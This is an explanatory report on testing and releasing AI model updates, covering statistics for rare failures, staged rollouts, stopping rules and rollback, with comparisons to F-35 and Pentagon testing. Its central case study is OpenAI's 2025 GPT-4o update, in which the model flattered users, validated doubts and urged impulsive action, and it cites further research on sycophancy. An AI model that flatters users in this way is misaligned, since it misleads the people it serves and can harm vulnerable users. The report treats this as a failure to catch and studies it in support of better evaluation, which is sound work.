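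After 200 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, which would take an association that sends 500 letters a week more than a year. If one trial fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the evaluator needs roughly 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Running 300 letters 100 times each gives 30,000 results, but these are weak evidence of how the system will handle the letters that tenants send next month. The grader's accuracy matters too. If an AI grader misses half of all leaks, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If it wrongly reports a leak once in 1,000 drafts, a person will have to read about 30 false reports from the 30,000 drafts.

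Showing that a rare failure has become more common is harder still. Suppose the rate triples from one to three in 10,000. In 30,000 trials of each version, the evaluator would expect about three failures from the old version and nine from the new. But if the two versions were equally reliable, the new one would still account for nine or more of 12 failures 7 per cent of the time, so even a tripling might not reach the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

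Military testers have had to manage with far fewer trials. Only 20 operational test flights were feasible for the Peacekeeper missile of the early 1980s, according to the National Research Council. Even 20 perfect flights would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. The evaluators relied largely on a model of the missile and used detailed measurements from each flight to check the model.

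More generally, the Council advised testing a system at the edge of what it can handle, where failures are common enough to study. The housing assistant, for example, might be tested on letters from two tenants with the same name. If the old version confuses the tenants in 1 per cent of such cases and the new one in 5 per cent, 500 trials of each would produce about five failures for the old version and 25 for the new, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

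To estimate everyday risk, the evaluator multiplies the failure rate in the stress test by how often the tested situation occurs in normal use. If one letter in 500 involves tenants with the same name, a 5 per cent failure rate on those letters adds one failure per 10,000 letters overall. This estimate covers only the cause the evaluator thought of, so the stress test can show that the new version is worse but not that it is safe.

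### Running many tests at once

A regression set may produce separate results for hundreds of functions. If an evaluator runs 200 tests at the 5 per cent significance level and nothing has changed, about ten will indicate a regression anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is less than one in 10,000.

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 200, or 0.00025. *LLMAdBench* uses a slightly less strict method, the Holm procedure, which ranks the results from the least to the most compatible with chance. The first must fall below 0.05 / 200, the second below 0.05 / 199, and so on, stopping at the first result that does not fall below its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5 per cent.

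This protection makes regressions easier to miss. Suppose the evaluator tests each function with 50 letters, and some letters newly fail while none newly pass. Five new failures are enough to signal a regression on a single one-sided test, but it takes 12 to pass the first corrected threshold. A function could break on 11 of the 50 letters, more than a fifth, without being flagged.

That is a poor trade-off when a false alarm takes a few more runs to check and a missed regression reaches every user. Testing in two rounds works better. In the first, the evaluator uses the ordinary 5 per cent threshold and treats every alarm as a suspicion. In the second, the evaluator tests only the suspected functions, on new letters. On average, only one in twenty false alarms would recur in the second round, while a large regression would usually show up again.

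One confirmed case of a severe fault is enough to stop a release, regardless of the significance test result. Suppose the assistant reveals one tenant's medical details to another, and the evaluator confirms that the draft contained them. Significance tests compare rates, so they aren't needed to establish that this fault exists.

Repeated attempts at the same test cause the opposite problem. Suppose a test detects a certain regression 80 per cent of the time. A developer who runs it five times on the faulty version has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one clean result. The evaluator should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. The same applies to slices of the results, because a developer who looks through 200 functions after the test and announces the ten that improved may be reporting only chance variation.

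### Using results from earlier versions

Larger samples would solve many of these problems, and an evaluator who has tested several versions already has many results to draw on. In its 2006 report, the National Research Council thought full operational tests were realistic only for major upgrades, so it proposed that testers use data from earlier stages to make the smaller tests in between more informative.

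Part of the proposal was to use earlier results to plan the next test. They can show which conditions made no difference, how much results vary, and where the system was weak. If the housing assistant's replies about rent have often gone wrong and its replies about parking never have, the evaluator can include more letters about rent in the next test. If the plan rests on a bad guess, the evaluator wastes some effort, but the test result still comes entirely from the new version.

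In its chapter on infrastructure, the Council also asked for an archive of test and field data that records the exact system used in each test, the conditions, and the details of each failure. Some of the services' test agencies kept archives, but none held all of this information. For an AI product, the equivalent is the configuration record and the result of every run on every item, since later paired comparisons require those individual results.

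The more ambitious idea was to combine old and new test results in one estimate. The National Research Council saw a "tremendous payoff" in doing this well, but it could cite few results and recommended a pilot study on a few programmes. In the 1990s an Air Force test centre had tried to gather all the test data on an upgrade to the B-1B bomber's defences into a single computer model, but the programme ended before completion.

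#### What borrowing does to an estimate

Evaluators can combine results from the old and new versions by counting each old trial as a fraction of a new one. A fraction of 0 ignores the old data, and a fraction of 1 treats the two versions as identical.

Suppose the old version failed 4 trials out of 400 and the new one fails 5 out of 100. The calculation starts from a *flat prior*, which treats every failure rate as equally likely before any evidence comes in. In practice, this adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. With weight *w* on the old data, the estimated failure rate of the new version is:

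(1 + 5 + 4*w*) / (2 + 100 + 400*w*)

The last column below supposes that the housing association will accept a failure rate of up to 3 per cent.

| Weight on old data | Old trials count as | Estimated failure rate | Probability that the true rate is above 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.9% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 3.5% | 60% |
| 1 | 400 | 2.0% | 7% |

The new version's results are the same in every row. An evaluator who ignores the old data would almost certainly hold the update back, but one who counts it in full would probably release it, even though the new version failed five times as often as the old one. Borrowing the old data hides the regression because it treats the two versions as alike, when a regression test is meant to check whether they are.

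A check for conflict would have caught this case. If the versions were equally reliable, at least five of the nine failures would fall among the 100 new trials only about 2 per cent of the time. But the check is weak in small samples. If the new version had failed twice in 100 trials, its observed failure rate would still be double the old one's, but a result at least that bad would occur by chance about a third of the time. An evaluator who therefore combined the data in full would estimate a failure rate of 1.4 per cent.

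The Council warned that Bayesian methods, which include this calculation, offer "considerable opportunities for abuse", and it asked for oversight and proper documentation. The obvious abuse is to choose the weight after seeing the new results, so the evaluator should fix it beforehand. The report should also show the estimate at a weight of 0, so readers can see how much of any favorable result comes from the old version's trials. Another sensible limit is to let the old trials count for no more than the new ones, as in the middle row.

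#### When borrowing is justified

Borrowing from old results is reasonable when the update could not plausibly affect the function being tested and a fresh sample agrees with those results. A new colour scheme in the app, for example, shouldn't change how the assistant calculates rent. After retraining, an evaluator can seldom be that sure about any function, so the main estimate should use only new data. The case for discarding old results also gets stronger as changes accumulate, even if each one is small.

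The two tests must also measure the same thing, with the same kind of tasks, route and grader. The National Research Council notes that military systems typically ran two to four times longer before their first failure in developmental tests than in operational ones. Combining results from both kinds of test would make a system look more reliable than its users would find it, even if the design had not changed. An AI developer's laboratory results may differ in the same way from the results of a trial with housing officers.

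Evaluators are most tempted to borrow results from the old version when failures are rare, because new evidence then takes so many trials to collect. If the old version had run 30,000 trials without a failure, a weight of 0.25 would make them count as 7,500, and the evaluator would need another 22,500 clean trials of the new version to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. At full weight, the evaluator would need no new trials and would credit the new version with a clean record without testing it.

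## Trials with users, gradual release and rollback

Even a large, well-scored test set measures only the product's answers, not what people do with them, and an update can change both.

Suppose the housing association's old assistant gets the rent wrong in 5 per cent of drafts, and officers catch four out of five of those mistakes. The wrong rent then appears in 1 per cent of the letters sent to tenants. The new version makes the mistake in only 3 per cent of drafts, but it writes so fluently that officers begin to skim and catch only half of the mistakes, so 1.5 per cent of letters are wrong. The new version would do better on the test set, but more tenants would get the wrong figure.

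A trial can find this because testers watch people work. The Department of Defense software manual tells test agencies to observe what users do and evaluate the results. Test plans must cover users' workload, their training and how much they trust the system. The manual also describes demonstrations at the end of each short development cycle, which let users say, "That's what I said, but it's not what I meant." Users in a trial also make requests that no test writer thought of, work in sessions that last all afternoon, and form habits over several weeks.

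### Three grades of test event

The F-35 test team involves pilots before the software is finished. According to DOT&E, the team's plan for the long-delayed version 30R08 has three main kinds of event, plus separate flights in which aircraft carry or fire a weapon.

| Event | Software and setting | What a good result supports | Equivalent for the housing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test event | Often an early version, in a small and tightly controlled flight | The new function works, or the repair held, in those conditions | Three officers try a new email feature on prepared letters |
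| Mission area trial | Early versions allowed, normally in a large joint exercise | The aircraft works with others in a more realistic setting | One team uses the assistant for a week with its usual databases and interruptions |
| Dedicated operational test | Generally the version squadrons will receive, on full missions against varied threats | Units can carry out the mission and survive | Several teams do their whole job with the release version, on quiet days and busy ones |

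By late 2025 the team had flown immature versions of the 30R08 software and taken them to large exercises. The flights kept revealing deficiencies, but DOT&E said it could not assess the software's effectiveness in combat because these events were not adequate for that purpose.

If testers find a fault in an early build, they should assume the release has it too until someone shows otherwise. But a successful trial is evidence only about the build that pilots flew, because the next change may undo the success. Similarly, an AI developer who gives customers a preview can act on their complaints at once, but shouldn't count their satisfaction as evidence about a later version.

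Simulation can replace some trials once testers have checked it against reality. The F-35 programme planned to deliver a 30R08 model for its combat simulator after limited regression testing. The test team must wait for formal accreditation, due in fiscal 2027, before using the model for operational tests. AI developers now use models to simulate users in long conversations, and these simulated users need a similar check against real ones.

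### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release, although it had done well in tests and pleased the people who tried it. The updated model showed *sycophancy*, a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

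The update combined several changes to post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

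Training may not fully explain the update's behavior. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

The update went through four kinds of review:

- *Offline evaluations* used fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
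- *Expert testers* on the staff talked to the model at length. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but their instructions did not mention sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.
- *Safety evaluations* could block a launch, but they concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.
- *An A/B test* gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using other versions. The users seemed to like it.

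*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a fuller account of the decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively.

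OpenAI launched HH because of positive signals from users. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. The testers' doubts were vague, though, and a company that stopped every launch over a vague doubt would release very little. OpenAI would have done better to delay the launch for a few days and find out what was bothering the testers.

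The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

On 2 May the company said it would start treating behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would also give expert testers more weight, add sycophancy tests, and sometimes offer a trial version to volunteers. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

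### Why a test of liking can reward flattery

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it measured much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded. OpenAI judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering users would tend to do well on all of these.

Experiments confirm that people often like flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6 per cent said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic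 one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. An A/B test that recorded only which system people chose would not have shown this difference.

Users may also fail to notice the harm. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the rule behind a set of numbers. Over three rounds, those who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average. The paper shows mathematically how this can happen even to a perfectly rational user. If an AI system picks examples that fit the user's guess, the user sees repeated confirmation and becomes sure of a belief with little evidence behind it.

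But the evidence is mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who did not know which chatbot they were using, if anything, disliked a version with extra sycophancy. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, choosing it 5.6 percentage points more often for a future task. One explanation the paper offers is that companies have already tuned their models to the level of sycophancy that users like. If so, an A/B test would show a developer when a model went past that level, but not whether the level was good for users.

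*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of people's preferences between AI answers. The preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. An average over all conversations would dilute the dangerous cases, in which the user is wrong. A developer should therefore score those conversations separately and ask people who know the subject to judge the answers.

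### What an operational test would have needed

Ordinary flattery was common enough for a small trial to find. If it appeared in one conversation in ten, a trial of 50 conversations would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one example. But the expert testers had already noticed something, so adding more testers of the same kind might not have changed the decision. A useful operational test would have had to differ from OpenAI's review in several ways.

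The trial would have needed typical users with their own problems, including people who wanted personal advice, a use that OpenAI later admitted had not been a primary focus. They would have needed to use the product for a week or more with its memory switched on, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Long trials are feasible, since OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already run a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users in that study had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, but it is a good reason to include heavy users.

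Some tasks, such as assessing a business plan with a fatal flaw, should have had an answer that experts agreed on beforehand. The testers could then have recorded whether users spotted the flaw after talking to the model, as well as whether they enjoyed the conversation.

The test would also have needed a fixed standard. OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic. Comparing HH with GG could have shown that sycophancy had increased, but a version no more sycophantic than GG would have passed.

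Finally, the testers would have had to report to someone other than the product's managers. The launch might still have gone ahead, since a Pentagon official can also field a system after a bad report. But whoever made the decision would have had a specific finding to consider, such as "users missed the flaw twice as often".

No trial of this size would have found the rarest harms. The New York Times uncovered nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show that a harm can be this serious and still be far too rare for a trial to detect, though they are not evidence about HH in particular, which was live for only a few days.

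### Whether later releases did better

OpenAI's sycophancy measurements clearly improved. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its main successor, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the successor may have learned to satisfy that kind of measure. The results of early A/B tests are more convincing: in a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common in those given to free users and 75 per cent less common in those given to paying users. OpenAI was now using A/B tests to look for sycophancy itself.

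In October 2025 Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to recognise harmful patterns over a long conversation. The same month OpenAI released an update that more than 170 mental health experts had helped prepare, and published new evaluation sets with it.

An update to ChatGPT in August 2026 was a harder case because tests with simulated users and real users gave different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in long, difficult conversations with simulated users, the share of the model's messages that broke OpenAI's policy on self-harm rose from 3.3 per cent with the June version to 9.9 per cent with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI saw no such rise in its experiments with real users. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and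 investigate why the results differed.

As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead with a release when one kind of evidence was worrying and another was reassuring. It had promised to block launches on imperfect evidence of bad behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", and this release is hard to reconcile with that promise. In OpenAI's favour, the online experiment measured bad answers instead of likes, the simulated conversations were deliberately extreme, and the company published the conflicting results. The new version also did better than the one from May. But OpenAI didn't publish the number of conversations behind the reassuring result, so outsiders can't tell whether the experiment could have detected a rise in bad answers.

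There is some public evidence that OpenAI has acted on its other promises. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* describes release notes for a minor update that mainly changed the style of answers, the kind of change OpenAI had not announced in April 2025. In September 2026 the company cancelled a model planned for October, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so it is willing to stop a launch.

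The commercial pressure remains, however. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### A gradual release with stopping rules

A developer can limit the damage from a missed fault by releasing an update in stages. Each stage needs a *stopping rule*, set in advance, that specifies what result will halt the release and who will decide. The Department of Defense manual similarly requires the test strategy to specify the criteria and the owner of each decision at its control gates. OpenAI's managers, by contrast, had already seen the favourable A/B results when they decided how much the testers' doubts mattered.

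The thresholds below are examples for a large chatbot:

| Stage | Who gets the update | What the developer looks for | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, on the exact public configuration | Strange behaviour, faults in long sessions | One severe failure is confirmed, or two testers separately report a change that nobody can explain |
| 1 per cent | Users chosen at random, for at least a week | Harmful answers, repeated requests, complaints | Harmful answers exceed those of the old version by an agreed number |
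| 10 per cent | Users in every language and on every price plan | Faults that affect one group, problems under load | Any group does worse by more than an agreed margin |
| Everyone | All users | The same measures, plus effects that take weeks to appear | Any earlier threshold is crossed |

Internal use can be valuable even though staff aren't typical users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model exposed new kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a later OpenAI model, describes evaluations that could block even internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff could use the model as a coding agent.

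The early users should be a random sample, but developers often release to paying customers first. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026 and extended its improved personalisation to free users and those on the cheap Go plan on 9 June, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). Free users' answers drew on a smaller set of past chats, so the first five weeks of use involved different people and a slightly different configuration from the later release.

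Stages also need to last long enough to be informative. HH's rollout reached every user in about a day.

### How many conversations a 1 per cent release needs

The number of users needed depends on how common the harmful behaviour is and how large a rise the developer wants to detect. For example, a developer might want to detect a rise in bad answers to people who express suicidal intent, on a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, the size of ChatGPT in late 2025. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of users express such intent in a given week. A 1 per cent release would reach 8 million people, about 12,000 of whom would express suicidal intent that week.

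Suppose the old version answers badly in 1 per cent of these conversations, and the developer wants to know if the new version has doubled that to 2 per cent. The developer compares the release group with an equally large group still on the old version. Call the two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The number of relevant conversations needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

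The figure 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real doubling at 80 per cent. With these rates:

*n* = 6.18 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 1,820

If each of the 12,000 people has one such conversation a week, the release group would produce 1,820 of them in just over a day. Finding these conversations is the larger task, because they are scattered among those of about 1.2 million users in each group. A program would have to search for them, and an AI grader or trained people would have to grade the answers.

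The developer can now set the stopping rule, which is to pause the release if the new version gives at least 12 more bad answers than the old one in 1,820 conversations each. That rule would detect a doubling in bad answers about four times in five, and would pause a harmless update about 3 per cent of the time. Checking every day would cause more false alarms, which is acceptable because a pause does little harm. But the developer shouldn't use good results from the first few hundred conversations as a reason to move to the next stage early.

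The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.2 per cent takes about 33,600 conversations in each group, or nearly three weeks of the release. If the grader wrongly marks one good answer in 100 as bad, detecting the original doubling takes about 3,050 conversations in each group instead of 1,820. A chatbot with a million weekly users would collect only 15 of these conversations a week from a 1 per cent release, so detecting the original doubling would take more than two years.

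A smaller developer therefore can't rely on a 1 per cent release to find rare harms, and has to test difficult conversations directly before release. The housing association, with 500 letters a week, would get only five a week from such a release, so it should give the update to one team instead.

A gradual release is also poor at detecting slow effects. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, so a week of conversations won't show it, however many users take part.

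### Failures that nobody logs

Monitoring depends on what the system records. The F-35's reliability figures understate how often pilots have to reset unstable mission systems in flight. A reset could have severe consequences in combat, but the maintenance software, ALIS, can't log one automatically. DOT&E says pilots have historically under-reported resets in debriefings. It has recommended for several years that the aircraft and its ground systems record every reset.

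A pilot who resets a system and finishes the mission may see little reason to report it. AI users work around failures in the same way:

| What the user does | Why the log shows no failure | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request or starts a new chat | It resembles normal use | Count near-identical requests made within a few minutes |
| Corrects the draft by hand | The correction happens outside the product | Compare drafts with the letters sent |
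| Switches to another model in the middle of a task | It resembles a preference | Record the switch and ask a sample of users why |
| Stops using the product for some tasks | Nothing happens to record | Compare the mix of tasks before and after the update, and interview users |
| Believes a wrong answer | The user doesn't know | Have experts check a random sample of answers |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. If housing officers correct fewer drafts after an update, the drafts may be better or the officers may have stopped reading them. The evaluator can find out which by having somebody check a sample of the letters the officers sent.

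Sycophancy can produce two of these hidden failures. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users who noticed it stopped conversing with the AI system and used it only for practical tasks. Other users may believe the praise, and they are likely to give it a thumbs-up.

Developers also miss failures they aren't looking for. In March 2025, a month before HH, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and OpenAI had not yet begun to search conversations for signs of distress. Somebody should read complaints as part of every release, because they can reveal faults that monitoring misses, as they did with Anthropic's serving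 faults later that year.

### Trying the rollback before it is needed

A stopping rule is of little use if the developer can't restore the old version. The Department of Defense manual requires developers to practise rollback during developmental testing, and operational testers to validate it under realistic conditions. The test agency must confirm that the rollback procedure exists, works and is efficient. It must do the same for data backups and plans to keep operating through a failure.

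In a realistic trial of the housing assistant, the evaluator would switch one team back to the old version on an ordinary working morning, while its members were halfway through their letters, and time the switch. The evaluator would then check that their unfinished drafts had survived, that the filters and database links still worked, and that the old version passed the fixed core of the regression set.

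The time a rollback takes matters for a large service. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back its update, to avoid causing new problems. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so at least 70 million people were using it on an average day. The change to the system prompt gave some protection in the meantime, but OpenAI notes that system prompts, though easy to change, affect a model's answers less than post-training does. A hurried new prompt is also an update, so a developer should test such a stopgap in advance too.

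### When rollback fails

A developer that rolls back an update may restore a version with the same fault. After users complained about HH, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. One of those updates was GG, the version OpenAI restored. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because that would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Developers could partly avoid this dilemma by releasing improvements in ability separately from changes in personality, so that they can withdraw one without the other.

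Customers can return to an old version only while the developer still offers it. OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before removing o3 from ChatGPT in August 2026 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5, according to The Decoder. A fault that takes four months to appear would emerge after either notice period had ended. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that some users were calling the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior just as OpenAI announced the older model's retirement date. These complaints don't establish that GPT-6.2 is worse, but users won't be able to switch back after that date.

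Going back to the old model doesn't undo an update's effects on stored data. The clearest example is an irreversible conversion of saved conversations, but other effects are harder to notice. If the assistant has saved a note that a tenant is "right about the overcharge", the old version will read that note and may repeat the mistake. The developer may also have collected thumbs-up ratings for flattering answers, and could train the next version on them. So the rollback plan should cover memories and feedback from the period when the faulty version was in use, and include writing to anyone who received a wrong letter.

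People also adapt to the model they use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that people deserve at least several months to move between models, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite the protests, according to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*. A rollback happens without months of notice. If it removes a flattering version that people have used for several months, those who depend on that version most may also need the most help with the change.

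Engineers adapt the software they maintain when the model changes. If the association rewrites its prompts to suit the new version and then has to go back, it will be running the old version with prompts that nobody has tested on it. The evaluator should save the old prompts, tools and settings together with the old model's name. In a rollback, the evaluator should restore them all at once and rerun the regression tests before staff resume work.

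## Fitting independent testing between releases

Suppose a full independent evaluation takes eight weeks and the developer releases a new version every four. Evaluators who start when version 1 comes out will finish when version 3 comes out, so their report will describe a version the developer has replaced twice.

Hiring more evaluators only partly solves this. One team could test every second version and two teams could test them all, but each report would still arrive eight weeks after the version it covers. A report can describe the current product only if the test is shorter, starts earlier or delays the release.

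### Anthropic's 12 launches in a year

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list 11 model launches between 5 February and 7 October, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add a twelfth on 9 November. The launches were 25 days apart on average, and only one gap was as long as eight weeks.

That average overstates the difficulty for customers who use only one of Anthropic's model lines. The table covers the four versions of Opus that the company both launched and replaced in 2026, with a hypothetical eight-week test of each starting on launch day.

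| Version | Launched | Test ends | Successor launched | Days the report describes the newest Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 2 April | 16 April | 14 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 11 June | 28 May | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 23 July | 24 July | 1 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 18 September | 22 September | 4 |

Customers would have had a finished report on the newest Opus for 19 of those 229 days. A 30-day test would have raised that to 109 days.

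A late report still has some value, because customers don't all move to the new version at once. Anthropic kept Opus 4.1 available through its API until August 2026, a year after the model's launch, but removed it from the Claude app that January.

Companies also make less visible updates between launches. In February, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant's answers without changing the model's name (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's developer notes have entries for 15 days in October. Many concern billing or administration, but on 7 October the company stopped agents on one of its services from opening a web page unless the page's address had already appeared in the session. This makes it harder for an attacker to extract data, but it could also break a task that used to work.

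One launch can involve two models. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that route questions on some topics to the older Opus 4.8, so anyone testing the product was testing both models.

The release notes omit how long outside evaluators had with each model before launch, so customers can't judge how thorough those evaluations could have been.

### How testing of the F-35 fell behind

F-35 testers have fallen behind a much slower schedule. In August 2024 the programme began loading a model of version 30R08 into its combat simulator. DOT&E did not expect it to be accredited for operational tests until early fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The programme originally planned to give 30R08 to squadrons in March 2023, at least three and a half years earlier.

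Even that date may be optimistic. The same chapter lists the last quarter of fiscal 2027 as the date for accrediting both the Maryland site and a second one in Nevada. The Air Force planned to open the Nevada site with the model from the 2023 combat trials, numbered six versions behind 30R08. The programme had plans to fund only two more releases of the simulator model after 30R08, although DOT&E wants one for every release of the aircraft's software.

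The test team was also short of staff. It held only three of the nine cybersecurity tests it had planned for fiscal 2025, mainly because so many of its cyber specialists had left. The programme office's spending priorities further limited the opportunities to test. Testers could use only permanently grounded aircraft. Developers needed the same aircraft for software work, so the team had to avoid tests that might disrupt that work. The tests that went ahead found further deficiencies.

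The third shortage was of aircraft. Funding and contract delays held up needed modifications to test aircraft, and DOT&E forecast that too few would be available to fly the main operational tests in realistic formations.

A developer can give many testers access to the same AI model at once, so evaluators don't have to wait their turn as military testers do for aircraft. But they still need specialists, for example to judge medical advice or attack a safeguard, and losing two or three could stop a small team's work.

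### A smaller test office

While the F-35 testers were losing staff, the Pentagon was cutting the office that oversees them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's May 2025 order also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times (2026). By September, authorised civilian posts had recovered from 30 to 45.

The cuts were uneven. A GAO table shows that the land warfare area went from 19 posts to five by January 2026, while cyber assessment went from ten to nine. The posts in the table total 89 before the cuts, but other accounts of the audit give 126. The other 37 may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished.

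According to GAO, the oversight list had between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year. Even with the shorter list, the office had 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from 2.1 before the order. This is a rough measure, because the count of posts includes administrators and leaves out military staff.

GAO reported in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff had more programmes to follow, some in fields they didn't know. The halt to the support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. An evaluator of a product with monthly releases would miss two versions in that time.

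As of February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, which is meant to field equipment quickly. Staff feared that the services could use this pathway to avoid tests that the law requires of major programmes. GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults, but it didn't report any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops as a result.

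#### The department's reasons

Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* quotes Hegseth as writing that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that affected how quickly the department could field the best systems. He expected to save $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he gave a broader reason for speeding up acquisition: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

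This concern has some merit. A weapon that is still being tested can't help anyone in a war, and a second layer of review may add delay without finding anything new. But the evidence that independent testing is what slows programmes down is weak. After the department and the Navy complained that a draft of its December 2025 report unfairly blamed testing for delays, GAO wrote that tests usually reveal problems that began with unrealistic plans. On the F-35, operational testers spent most of fiscal 2025 waiting for a version of the 30R08 software stable enough to test.

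### The order to deploy new models within 30 days

Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI. In a memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with AI companies to get their latest models to military users within 30 days of public release. Meeting that schedule would be a primary criterion for future model purchases. GenAI.mil, one of the projects in the memorandum, is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models.

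The memorandum describes military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

It doesn't describe any test that a model must pass during the 30 days. Officials have to measure how fast they deploy models, how much people use them and how the models affect missions. They also have to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". The department's September instruction on software goes a little further, because teams must check that an AI capability's benchmarks are good enough before they deploy it. The department's AI test manual doesn't help, since it excludes generative AI.

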